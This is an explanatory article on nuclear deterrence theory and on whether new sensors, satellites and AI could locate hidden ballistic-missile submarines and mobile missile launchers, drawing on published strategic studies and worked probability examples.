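# Deterrence of weapons of mass destruction in an age of AI and other new technologies

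## What is deterrence, and what does it depend on?

Deterrence means preventing an act by persuading whoever is considering it that it would fail or do them more harm than good. States practised it with armies and fortresses long before 1945, but the theory dates from the nuclear age. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has been used in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of the American armed forces, until then to win wars, would now have to be to prevent them. An essay on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear strategy from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites his remark. Strategists now disagree about whether ideas developed for bombers and missiles still hold when software can search for hidden forces, advise leaders and break into networks.

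In 1948, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to cover atomic and radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any later invention of comparable destructive effect (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons*, 1990). But deterrence theory developed almost entirely around nuclear weapons.

"Emerging technology" also needs a definition, since almost any technology could be called new. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, counts a technology as new if no military has yet openly deployed it on a significant scale, so that its effects on nuclear stability still lie mostly ahead. This excludes the American interceptors already deployed against long-range missiles but includes cyberweapons, which states have used but nobody has seen tested in a major war. Trinkunas and Lin (2026),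 in their *Introduction* to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, adopt the same definition. Under this definition, most claims about how emerging technologies affect deterrence are forecasts.

### Punishment, denial and compellence

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. The standard case is the threat to destroy an attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed, for instance by stationing enough troops on a border to stop an invasion. The United States relies on both to keep Russia out of the Baltic states and North Korea out of South Korea, according to *Disrupting Deterrence* (Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force.

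Denial is easier to believe than punishment, because a state that relies on it only has to convince its enemy that it would defend itself, which few would doubt. A state that threatens punishment has to convince its enemy that it would retaliate after the damage is done, when retaliation no longer protects anybody. But denial is much harder to achieve against nuclear missiles. Even if a defence stops nine warheads out of ten, the rest may still destroy several cities.

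A government must also plan for deterrence to fail, and the forces that deter best are not always those that would limit the damage if it did. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) treated balancing these two aims as a problem of rational choice and proposed criteria for that choice.

Compellence is the attempt to make someone do something, or stop something they are already doing. A threat to retaliate if Soviet troops seized West Berlin was deterrence, while the American demand in 1962 that Moscow remove its missiles from Cuba was compellence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that deterrence has failed once the state making the threat has had to use force, whereas a compellent strategy can include some force from the start. This distinction is a Western one, and Russian strategists tend to see deterrence as a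 continuum that continues into war.

### Capability, credibility and communication

A threat deters only if the state can carry it out, the enemy believes it would, and the enemy knows what would trigger it. A U.S. Naval Institute (1964) article argued that the deterring state needs the means to act, and that its enemy must understand that the state has them and decide that the risks exceed the gains. The article cites President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which included all three requirements in a promise to make clear to any aggressor that enough American forces would survive a first strike and get through the aggressor's defences to inflict unacceptable losses.

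The economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1960s work still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, added reassurance as a condition. In Lonergan's summary, the target must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Schelling also held that the deterring state must know what its enemy values, because threatening something the enemy would happily give up will not deter it.

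Credibility was the hardest part of deterrence for Cold War governments. Washington at first threatened massive nuclear retaliation against Soviet aggression in general, but once the Soviet Union could reply in kind, the threat became a bluff that Moscow might call, as *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* recounts. The problem was worst when the United States was protecting its allies. *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* identifies the credibility of American punishment as a central problem for the alliance, since it was unclear whether a president would accept the loss of American cities to avenge European ones. Schelling's answer was a threat that leaves something to chance, in which a state raises the risk of a war that neither side fully controls.

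### Why survival matters more than numbers

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for RAND, argued that having nuclear weapons is not enough to deter an attack, because the weapons may not survive it. Many politicians and writers in the 1950s had assumed that deterrence was automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, it would still be folly for the Russians to attack. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets, but Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater itself, each would have only about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

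Deterrence, he concluded, takes a capability to "strike second", which strategists now call a second-strike capability: the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Comparing the size of two arsenals before a war misses this, because a single old bomb dropped on an airfield can destroy a great many modern aircraft. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force:

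- It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents.
- It must survive the enemy's attack.
- Leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
- The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel.
- They must penetrate the enemy's air defences.
- They must destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

A force that fails any one of these six requirements does not retaliate. The attacker can study all six in advance and choose when to strike, so it may be confident of the outcome even when the defender is not. Wohlstetter warned that the United States might lack the power to deter at critical junctures in the 1960s. No attack came, perhaps because the new submarines and silo missiles arrived in time, or perhaps because Soviet leaders never came near to wanting such a war. His forecast is therefore hard to judge, but his distinction between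 striking first and striking second has lasted.

The parts of a modern arsenal meet these requirements in different ways. Missiles in silos, which are hardened underground tubes, can fire within minutes and are closely linked to commanders. But an enemy knows exactly where they are, so they can survive an accurate attack only if they are launched before it lands. Trinkunas and Lin attribute much of the time pressure in a nuclear crisis to this weakness. They also give it as the reason for the American posture of launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead has landed.

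Bombers can take off on an alarm and turn back if it proves false. But they are easy targets on the ground, and in the air they are slow and have to get past defences. In Wohlstetter's day, many people believed that a third of the American bomber force was always aloft and ready for combat. He calculated from Senate hearings that the aircraft spent about four percent of their time in the air, some of it without bombs.

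Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry and fire missiles and survive by moving and hiding. Russia, China and North Korea all have them. Wohlstetter objected that scattering truck-borne missiles along public roads loosens control over them and raises the risk of accidents and of political trouble in the countries concerned.

Ballistic-missile submarines (SSBNs) carry long-range nuclear missiles under the sea, where they are very hard for an enemy to find. Chyba calls the American ones "effectively invisible". But a submarine in port is as exposed as a bomber on a runway, and one deep underwater is hard to reach by radio.

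Retaliating with any of these weapons requires an order. Leaders detect an attack and order nuclear use through the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which consists of sensors, people, procedures and communications. The Modern War Institute cites an estimate that the American NC3 system is made up of more than 250 smaller systems on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space. An attacker who could disable it could prevent retaliation without having to find every missile.

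### When would a first strike pay?

A small piece of algebra shows how much turns on survival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the attacker's choice in a form that draws on the political scientist Robert Powell's models of brinkmanship from 1988 and 1990. Let p be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of what the attacker would gain, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of mounting the attack. A state that waits keeps the peace it has, which counts as zero. Striking is worth more than waiting only if

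p × V > (1 − p) × D + I

Dividing by p gives the smallest gain that would make an attack worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

Suppose the damage is 100 and the cost of attacking is 1, in any unit. With a one-in-ten chance of disarming the enemy, the gain has to exceed (1 + 90) / 0.1, or 910, for an attack to be worthwhile. That is more than nine times the damage that the attacker risks. The threshold falls to 102 at even odds and to about 12 at nine in ten. The last column below repeats the calculation with twice the damage.

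| Chance of disarming the enemy (p) | Gain needed if D = 100 | Gain needed if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 1,810 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 3 |

Doubling the damage roughly doubles the gain an attacker needs, whereas raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts it to less than an eighth. To restore the old threshold after that rise in p, the defender would need to threaten about nine times as much damage. This illustrates Wohlstetter's argument, and it is why strategists worry about any technology that might raise p, and about a leader who believes p has risen even if it hasn't.

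This simple condition leaves out several things that have mattered in real crises. It treats a strike as a complete success or a complete failure, while an actual attack might leave the enemy with three warheads or thirty. More seriously, it gives waiting a value of zero, but leaders who fear that the enemy is about to strike expect to lose by waiting. Suppose they put the chance of being attacked at one in five and expect the same damage of 100. Waiting is then worth minus 20, and at even odds of success the gain they need from striking drops from 102 to 62. Once they think an enemy attack is slightly more likely than not, it drops to zero, and they might strike with nothing to win. Jervis made the general point in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to attack early, on little evidence.

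The evidence may also be false. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for war sounded by mistake, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Trinkunas and Lin retell the episode from Scott Sagan's historical work. A war that started this way would not have resulted from weighing V against D. Schelling (1960) discussed accidental war and complained that novelists had been more explicit about it than analysts. There is a strong case for survivable forces as protection against such a war, because a government that can absorb an attack and still retaliate has time to check whether an alarm is real.

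Deterrence also depends on the people making the decisions. Fear and haste distort judgment, and Trinkunas and Lin even call the assumption of rational leaders untenable. Domestic politics can push a government towards war however strong the other side's deterrent is. Mazarr and colleagues rank an aggressor's motives first among the factors that govern deterrence: how much it resents the existing order, how desperate it is, and whether it thinks time is against it. They found that marginal improvements in capability rarely if ever decide whether deterrence fails. This finding is a reason for caution about the algebra, whose results depend almost entirely on capability.

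### Stability and the security dilemma

Strategists use the word "stability" for two conditions. One, crisis stability, holds when neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Chyba cites missiles carrying several warheads, each able to hit a separate target, as an example of a weapon that can undermine it. If a missile in a silo carries ten warheads, an enemy can hope to destroy all ten by using one or two of its own, so both sides have a reason to shoot first. The same missile on a submarine does not create this incentive, because the enemy cannot find the submarine, but it may still add to fears of an overwhelming attack.

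Arms-race stability holds when neither side feels driven to enlarge or change its forces. Jervis contrasted two hypothetical worlds. In one, both sides rely on land-based missiles. Each side's missiles can destroy the other's, so neither can ignore what the other builds. In the other world, both sides rely on submarines, whose missiles cannot destroy the other side's submarines. Each government can then decide how much destruction it must be able to inflict to deter its rival, and stop building once it has that ability, whatever its rival does.

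He conceded that governments might keep counting missiles anyway, as a sign of resolve. Part of his case is also dated. In 1978 submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. Chyba describes a revolution in accuracy since then, which is said to make even extremely hardened targets vulnerable, so a submarine fleet can now look like a threat to the other side's silos.

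Many arms races stem from what Jervis called the security dilemma: many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Before 1914, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid German coasts, cut off German trade and isolate German colonies, whether or not Britain intended to. Germany built a fleet of its own, which Britain saw as a threat.

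Nuclear weapons reverse the dilemma, because a state that defends its cities now threatens the other side's ability to retaliate. In *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, Nelson (2025) argues that certain uses of new technology would strengthen defences or ease the dilemma, above all if the technology spreads and arms control limits the qualities of weapons instead of their number.

Stability at the nuclear level can make smaller wars more likely. Glenn Snyder described this effect, now called the stability-instability paradox, in 1965. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, either may feel free to fight below that level, in what Snyder called "a range of minor ventures". The usual example is South Asia, where India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, a year later. Militarised crises followed in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025 (Sood,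 2026, *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*). According to South Asian Voices, the two governments kept their nuclear signalling muted in May 2025 while the conventional fighting escalated. The room for such fighting depends on what leaders believe. *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) argues that the chance of a conventional war turning nuclear depends on decision-makers' perceptions, which can change.

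### Has deterrence prevented nuclear war?

Many scholars credit nuclear weapons with the absence of war between the major powers since 1945. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig summarizes the reasoning that striking first means destroying oneself when each side can absorb an attack and still answer with a devastating one. Kenneth Waltz is the best-known defender of the wider view that peace depends on the distribution of power and the cost of war. The war in Ukraine gives these views some support. Russia raised the alert status of its nuclear forces early in the invasion, and the NATO states sent Ukraine money, intelligence and weapons but did not join the fighting. In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park describes the nuclear balance between the outside powers as a "strategic ceiling" over a brutal conventional war.

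Sceptics reply that the explanation came after the fact. Zagare, a critic of this school, points out that older theory predicted peace when great powers were evenly matched, yet both world wars broke out between evenly matched powers. He argues that theorists then added the destructiveness of war to explain why the prediction had failed. Other possible causes of the long peace include the memory of two world wars and the fact that neither superpower badly needed what the other had.

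Fear of retaliation also explains some cases of restraint poorly. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, even though its enemy had none and it lost the war. A moral taboo explains that case at least as well, though fear of Moscow's reaction may have played a part. Russia's nuclear weapons have not stopped Ukraine, which has none, from crippling the Black Sea Fleet and bombing Russian oil installations. At Volk airfield, one officer's judgment kept the interceptors on the ground.

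Deterrence is probably a large part of why nuclear powers have so often stopped short of fighting each other directly, but it is much harder to say how safe it has made them. If the risk of nuclear war had been a steady five percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945 would have been under two percent, so a risk that high looks unlikely. At one percent a year, the chance would have been 44 percent. We therefore can't tell from the record alone whether the yearly risk was one percent or a hundred times smaller.

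## Can new sensors and AI find hidden missiles and submarines?

The chance that a first strike disarms an enemy depends mostly on whether the attacker can find the enemy's hidden weapons. New sensors have probably not made submarines in the open ocean much easier to find, and published studies give few reasons to expect a sudden change. Mobile missile launchers are in more danger, especially in a small country whose enemies can fly close to it and watch most of its roads.

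To destroy a hidden missile or submarine, an attacker must search the area where it could be, detect a signal against the background, identify the source, track it until the moment of attack, and then hit it. The weapon survives if the attacker fails at any one of these steps. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of success at each step would complete all five only 59 percent of the time. A new sensor usually helps with one or two steps, so a longer detection range is weak evidence that submarines or missiles have become vulnerable.

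### Searching for a submarine

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, starts from a sensor that detects any submarine within a fixed distance and never gives a false alarm. If the submarine stays still, a hunter can cover the area in parallel strips, as if mowing a lawn, and will certainly have found it by the end. But a moving submarine may wander into a strip that the hunter has already covered. The chance of finding it by time t is then roughly

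P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the time it takes to cover the whole area once. The hunter has a 63 percent chance of success after one T, 95 percent after three and 99 percent after about 4.6, and never reaches certainty.

Stefanick applies this reasoning to an American hunt for Russian or Chinese ballistic-missile submarines (SSBNs). Both countries keep theirs mostly in bastions, protected waters near their own coasts. Each country's bastions cover about 3 million square kilometres. In the example, ten American attack submarines look for five SSBNs. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres. The Americans even know which fifth of the area each SSBN is in.

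Covering the area once still takes 63 days. After 60 days the Americans have about a 10 percent chance of having found all five submarines. After 180 days that chance rises to 77 percent, and the chance of having found any given submarine is 95 percent. These numbers overstate the attacker's chances, because the example assumes that nobody interferes with the search. Hunting in both countries' bastions at once would also occupy 20 of the US Navy's roughly 50 attack submarines.

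Fetter and Sankaran (2024) calculate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that American SSBNs can use almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and remain within range of targets in Russia. That is about a hundred times the area in the example above.

Real sensors also sometimes miss a submarine that is there or report one that isn't. Searching a large, noisy area involves thousands or millions of decisions every hour about whether a submarine is present, and nearly all of them concern empty water. Making the software more sensitive helps it detect faint submarines, but it then produces more false alarms than operators can handle.

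Errors of both kinds make tracking harder. Six hours after the last contact, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,000 square kilometres. When a new contact appears in that circle, the software must classify it as the same submarine, a different one, a decoy or noise. A wrong classification can start a false track that looks just like a real one. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power. This limits how much AI could improve a system whose sensors produce poor data.

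### What each kind of sensor can detect

A submarine hunting another relies mainly on passive sonar, a set of underwater microphones, because it makes no sound. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a noise and perhaps a rough distance, so the hunter has to manoeuvre and take several bearings to work out the target's position. This is hard to keep up unless the hunter is faster or quieter than the target. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that a British and a French one, HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

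The range at which sonar can detect a submarine depends heavily on the submarine's speed. One Chinese naval study estimated the ranges at which foreign sensors could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a gap of about 250 kilometres between Japanese islands. For a long array of microphones on the seabed, the estimates were 5 to 63 kilometres for a slow submarine and 50 to 90 kilometres for a fast one. For an array towed behind a ship, the lowest estimate was one kilometre. Range also depends on background noise, which in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that a warming ocean will change how sound travels underwater, so navies can't assume that today's detection ranges will last.

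Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can detect a submarine that makes almost no noise. However, the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives its crew time to turn away. The pulse also reveals the sonar's position. A navy can reduce this problem by placing silent receivers away from the transmitter, but it still needs a transmitter in the area, which is much easier to arrange in its own waters than in the enemy's.

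Magnetic detectors measure the small distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion shrinks with the cube of distance, which limits what a better instrument can achieve. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at MIT, uses the formula

d = (μ × m / 2πB)^(1/3)

Here d is the greatest detection distance, m is the submarine's magnetic strength, B is the weakest magnetic field the instrument can measure, and μ is a physical constant. An instrument ten times as sensitive can detect the submarine only 2.2 times as far away.

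Quantum sensors detect tiny disturbances through their effects on atoms, electrons or superconducting circuits. Hospitals use some of them to map brain activity, and these can measure magnetic fields about 500 million times weaker than the Earth's. By this formula, that sensitivity gives a range of a little over 10 kilometres. But Coy notes that random fluctuations about a hundred times stronger than those fields remain even after filtering. Using those fluctuations as B in the formula cuts the range to under 3 kilometres. The technology is also not entirely new, since a detector for US Navy helicopters already relies on a quantum effect. Its manufacturer gives it a range of 1,200 metres.

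Even a reliable quantum sensor would not solve the search problem. Assuming a sensor range of 5 kilometres, Fetter and Sankaran estimate that scanning the American patrol area once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft in constant operation, comparable to the number of commercial airliners in flight at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, comparable to the number of ships at sea. They think such sensors could be useful at choke points, where submarines have to pass close by. The defender could respond by releasing hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine.

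Radar can't penetrate seawater, so a radar satellite can detect a submarine only by its effect on the surface. A fast, shallow submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the waves are undetectable when the submarine is moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres. SSBNs on patrol move slowly and stay deep, so radar is a greater danger to attack submarines moving fast through shallow water.

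Lidar can detect objects underwater by sending laser pulses from an aircraft or satellite and measuring the light that returns. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* reports that a US Navy programme achieved detection down to 200 metres. But clouds block the light, and average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait ranges from 50 to nearly 80 percent. Fears about lidar grew after Chinese scientists described Guanlan, an ocean-science satellite project, as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick argues that tracking a submarine requires more frequent and denser coverage than mapping the optical properties of the sea. He estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts firing 2,000 times a second, and that any object about 10 metres across would still produce a false contact.

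Underwater drones could carry several of these sensors, but their energy supply is limited. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or 2,780 kilometres at about 9. It would last roughly one day at the higher speed and twelve at the lower, while a nuclear submarine stays at sea for months. Drones could in theory take turns following a submarine, but nobody would know its route in advance, so a replacement would have to be waiting within signalling range wherever it went. Stefanick calculates that with a signalling range of 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

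### How much AI helps

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026, *International Security*) is the most recent broad survey of these technologies, covering quantum sensors, satellites, lidar, advanced acoustic sensors and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar signals can improve the detection of SSBNs. It describes this improvement as evolutionary and considers a threat to the submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an MIT seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez said that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the present technical limits on detection, and that satellites and lidar would need advances far beyond anything now plausible.

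AI can help with sonar because a neural network trained on many recordings may learn to separate the faint sound of a submarine's machinery from the noise of ships and waves. It can also combine data from widely spaced sensors, and Breaking Defense (2024) described antisubmarine warfare as already "a battle of machines", in which algorithms combine clues from scores of them. Stefanick reports that the most successful systems combine neural networks with knowledge of ocean physics, and that their performance still declines as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Training these networks is also difficult because the recordings a navy most needs, those of the enemy's newest submarines moving slowly, are the hardest to get.

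Both authors rely on unclassified research, and a navy with a breakthrough would keep it secret. Their forecasts also cover decades, and AI systems have become much more capable just since Stefanick's article passed US security review in February 2024. The physical limits are more certain than the forecasts, because no program can recover a sound that never reached the microphone. But much of the data navies already collect may contain faint signals that current software misses, and nobody outside those navies knows how many.

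### The case for transparent oceans

Late in the Cold War, the ocean was close to transparent for the United States. American attack submarines followed Soviet SSBNs from port and through their patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." Because the Americans began tracking at the harbour mouth, they avoided the months of searching described above. This is strong evidence that a sea-based force can become vulnerable even though the ocean is vast.

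The case for transparency can also rest on many imperfect sensors working together. If ten sensors each miss a passing submarine 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it only about 3 percent of the time. China is building a network on this principle. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a plan with five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. In an exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared ocean data and tracks in real time. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, reports that Chinese leaders call their seabed sensors part of an "Undersea Great Wall".

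The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that drones will eventually be able to follow American ballistic missile submarines. Passive sonar is poor at detecting small, slow drones, and a submarine that used active sonar to find them would reveal its own position.

The Cold War precedent depended on a large American lead in quietness. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead over Russia or China. In 2021 an American general said Russia's Severodvinsk attack submarine was nearly as quiet as American ones. Chinese SSBNs are probably noisier, but a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis had begun. The United States would have to trail them continuously in peacetime, as it did with Soviet ones.

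Stefanick's main argument is that sensors protect submarines near home more than they threaten submarines far away. A country can connect seabed microphones in its own waters to shore by cable, repair them, use active sonar freely and guard them with aircraft, while an intruding attack submarine has to stay silent. The intruder has to find an SSBN before the defender finds the intruder, and its odds depend on how fast each side searches. If the intruder would need 60 days on average to find an SSBN, and the defender's sensors would need 20 to find the intruder, the defender succeeds first three times out of four. An SSBN that suspects it is being followed can also lead the follower across the defender's sensors, a tactic Cold War CIA analysts called "delousing".

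On this view, China's programmes mainly threaten American attack submarines in the western Pacific. In 2017 Chinese state media announced that China would invest more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years in an underwater surveillance network for the South and East China Seas, where American SSBNs have little reason to go. Russia has placed sonar systems on the seabed of its Arctic waters and advertised an underwater drone called Surrogat, which can imitate a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 kilometres. Clark agrees that new sonar alone will not make the oceans transparent. The Guardian suggests that contested sea lanes will be closely watched, while submarines will remain hard to find in remote, deep waters.

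The home advantage argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the defender still controls the air and sea surface in its bastion. A country losing a conventional war might lose its patrol aircraft and seabed cables first, and its SSBNs would then depend on their own quietness. The home advantage also does little to help a country with only a few submarines, since an enemy can concentrate on one or two harbour exits.

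### Finding mobile launchers on land

On land, most of the recent debate starts from *The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 article by Lieber and Press, which argues that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. One reason is the revolution in accuracy that Chyba describes. A Belfer Center policy brief estimates that the chance of one submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo has risen from about 9 percent to about 90 percent. At those rates, an attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would once have left about 182 intact. Today it would leave about 20, and a second warhead for each silo would reduce that to about two.

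Lieber and Press argue that better sensors make missiles and submarines harder to hide. A review published by ISSF, an online forum on security studies, summarizes their argument that drones, unattended sensors and cyberspying now add to what satellites and aircraft collect, and that the results arrive continuously and in real time. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid cutting its arsenal.

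Fetter and Sankaran examine what satellites can contribute. Operators launched about 100 satellites a year between 2000 and 2010, and more than 2,800 in 2023. The American company Planet has 21 small satellites that can photograph a given place six times a day on average, in enough detail to show objects half a metre across, and it plans to increase this to up to 30 times a day. If the photographs were evenly spaced, a missile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres between one photograph and the next at six a day, but only 32 kilometres at 30 a day.

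Cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, however, and these conditions occur together over land only about 30 percent of the time. Using weather records for 2021, Fetter and Sankaran found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through clouds. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that covering an area 75 percent of the time, in one-metre detail, would take 88 of them at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of these could provide persistent coverage. But each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study. Matching all 88 would take very roughly 9,000 small satellites and cost $45 billion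 to $90 billion, compared with about $88 billion for the larger ones. Some strategists expect AI to make constellations of that size cheap.

### Telling a launcher from a truck

A satellite network would produce far more images than people could examine, so software would have to pick out the launchers. Fetter and Sankaran warn that software that misidentified only 0.01 percent of other vehicles as launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, which may be reasonable for a country as large as China but is much too high for North Korea, where traffic is light.

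They also describe a US Air Force program that had learned to recognize a missile from images taken at an oblique angle. Given images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. The test was in 2021, and newer systems are probably much better. The gap between accuracy and confidence is still a serious problem, because a leader deciding whether to attack would see only the reported confidence.

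A country can deliberately make its missile launchers harder for an attacker's software to recognise. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can cause a neural network to misclassify it. Changes designed for one network often fool others, so the country may not need access to the attacker's software. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such changes. But the country can't count on success either, because a pattern painted on a launcher has to work from many angles and against radar as well as cameras, and its designers can't test it against the real system.

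Simpler methods may work as well. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel inside what looked like an ordinary lorry, among hundreds of thousands of real ones. Better image recognition helps little if the missile carrier and a real lorry look the same from above. Crews can also hide launchers in tunnels, jam radar satellites or feed them false echoes, communicate by cable instead of radio, and set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. But a tunnel hides a launcher only until it comes out, and disguised launchers in civilian traffic revive Wohlstetter's worries about control.

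Those hunting for missiles will adapt as well. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the search for them as evolving in response to each other. The side hiding its missiles has one lasting advantage, which is that it can save its best tricks for wartime. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot missile-defence system failed at first because incoming Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused its software. Engineers made eleven modifications before it worked against them. An attacker trying to destroy a nuclear arsenal in a single strike would have no chance to make repeated corrections like these.

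### Hitting a target that moves

Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in half an hour. The attacker can send new coordinates to the missile in flight, but the United States has avoided equipping its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy would interfere. Without such updates, the attacker must destroy every place the launcher could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen nuclear warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can choose between roads or drive across country.

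38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for North Korea's short- and medium-range missiles and reports preparations to build many more. These missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attacker may not know which launchers have nuclear-armed missiles. The attacker would need 1,000 warheads to target 200 launchers with five each, or 7,200 to target them with three dozen each. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

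A barrage on that scale is hard to imagine, but North Korea's enemies could instead use aircraft or short-range missiles from nearby bases and ships, which could reach a launcher within minutes of a sighting. The country is also small enough for drones flying outside its borders to watch part of its road network. Lieber and Press's argument is therefore much stronger for North Korea than for Russia or China, where launchers can retreat deep inland behind air defences. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that technologically mature and determined states can offset the new dangers to their nuclear forces, but are unsure whether those states would consider countermeasures enough or would also build more weapons.

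Surveillance can raise the risk of war even if it never allows continuous tracking. Mobile launchers spend much of their time in garrisons, and submarines spend much of theirs in port. If satellites reveal that a country is preparing to move them, its enemy may see a last chance to strike before they disperse. The country might respond by dispersing them earlier in a crisis, which could itself look like preparation for war, or by relying on launch on warning.

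### Destroying every submarine

To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to destroy the whole force. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has the same, independent probability of destroying each. The chance of destroying all ten is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all five of five | Chance of destroying all ten of ten | Average number of survivors out of ten |
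|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

An attacker that can destroy 90% of an enemy's submarines will usually still face retaliation. Under Tan's condition for a first strike, if retaliation counts as a loss of 100 and the attack itself as a loss of 1, raising that share to 99% lowers the gain needed to justify an attack from about 189 to about 12.

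Governments do not publish how many submarines they have on patrol. The United States has 14 SSBNs, some of which are always in port or under repair, so ten at sea is plausible in a crisis. Stefanick assumes that Russia has five at sea from a planned fleet of about ten, and that China has five from about eight. Britain and France each aim to keep at least one at sea. If only one is there, the attacker's chance of complete success is the same as its chance against a single submarine, 0.90 or 0.99.

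A single surviving submarine can do enormous damage. Under New START, each American ballistic missile submarine had 20 usable missile tubes. With five warheads on each missile, a load Fetter and Sankaran use to calculate patrol areas, one submarine could deliver 100 warheads.

The table is based on the assumption that each submarine's fate is independent of the others', which is unlikely to be true. The attacker would probably use the same sensors and software against all ten. A secret breakthrough that works against one submarine would therefore probably work against the rest, and a decoy that defeats the software once can do so ten times.

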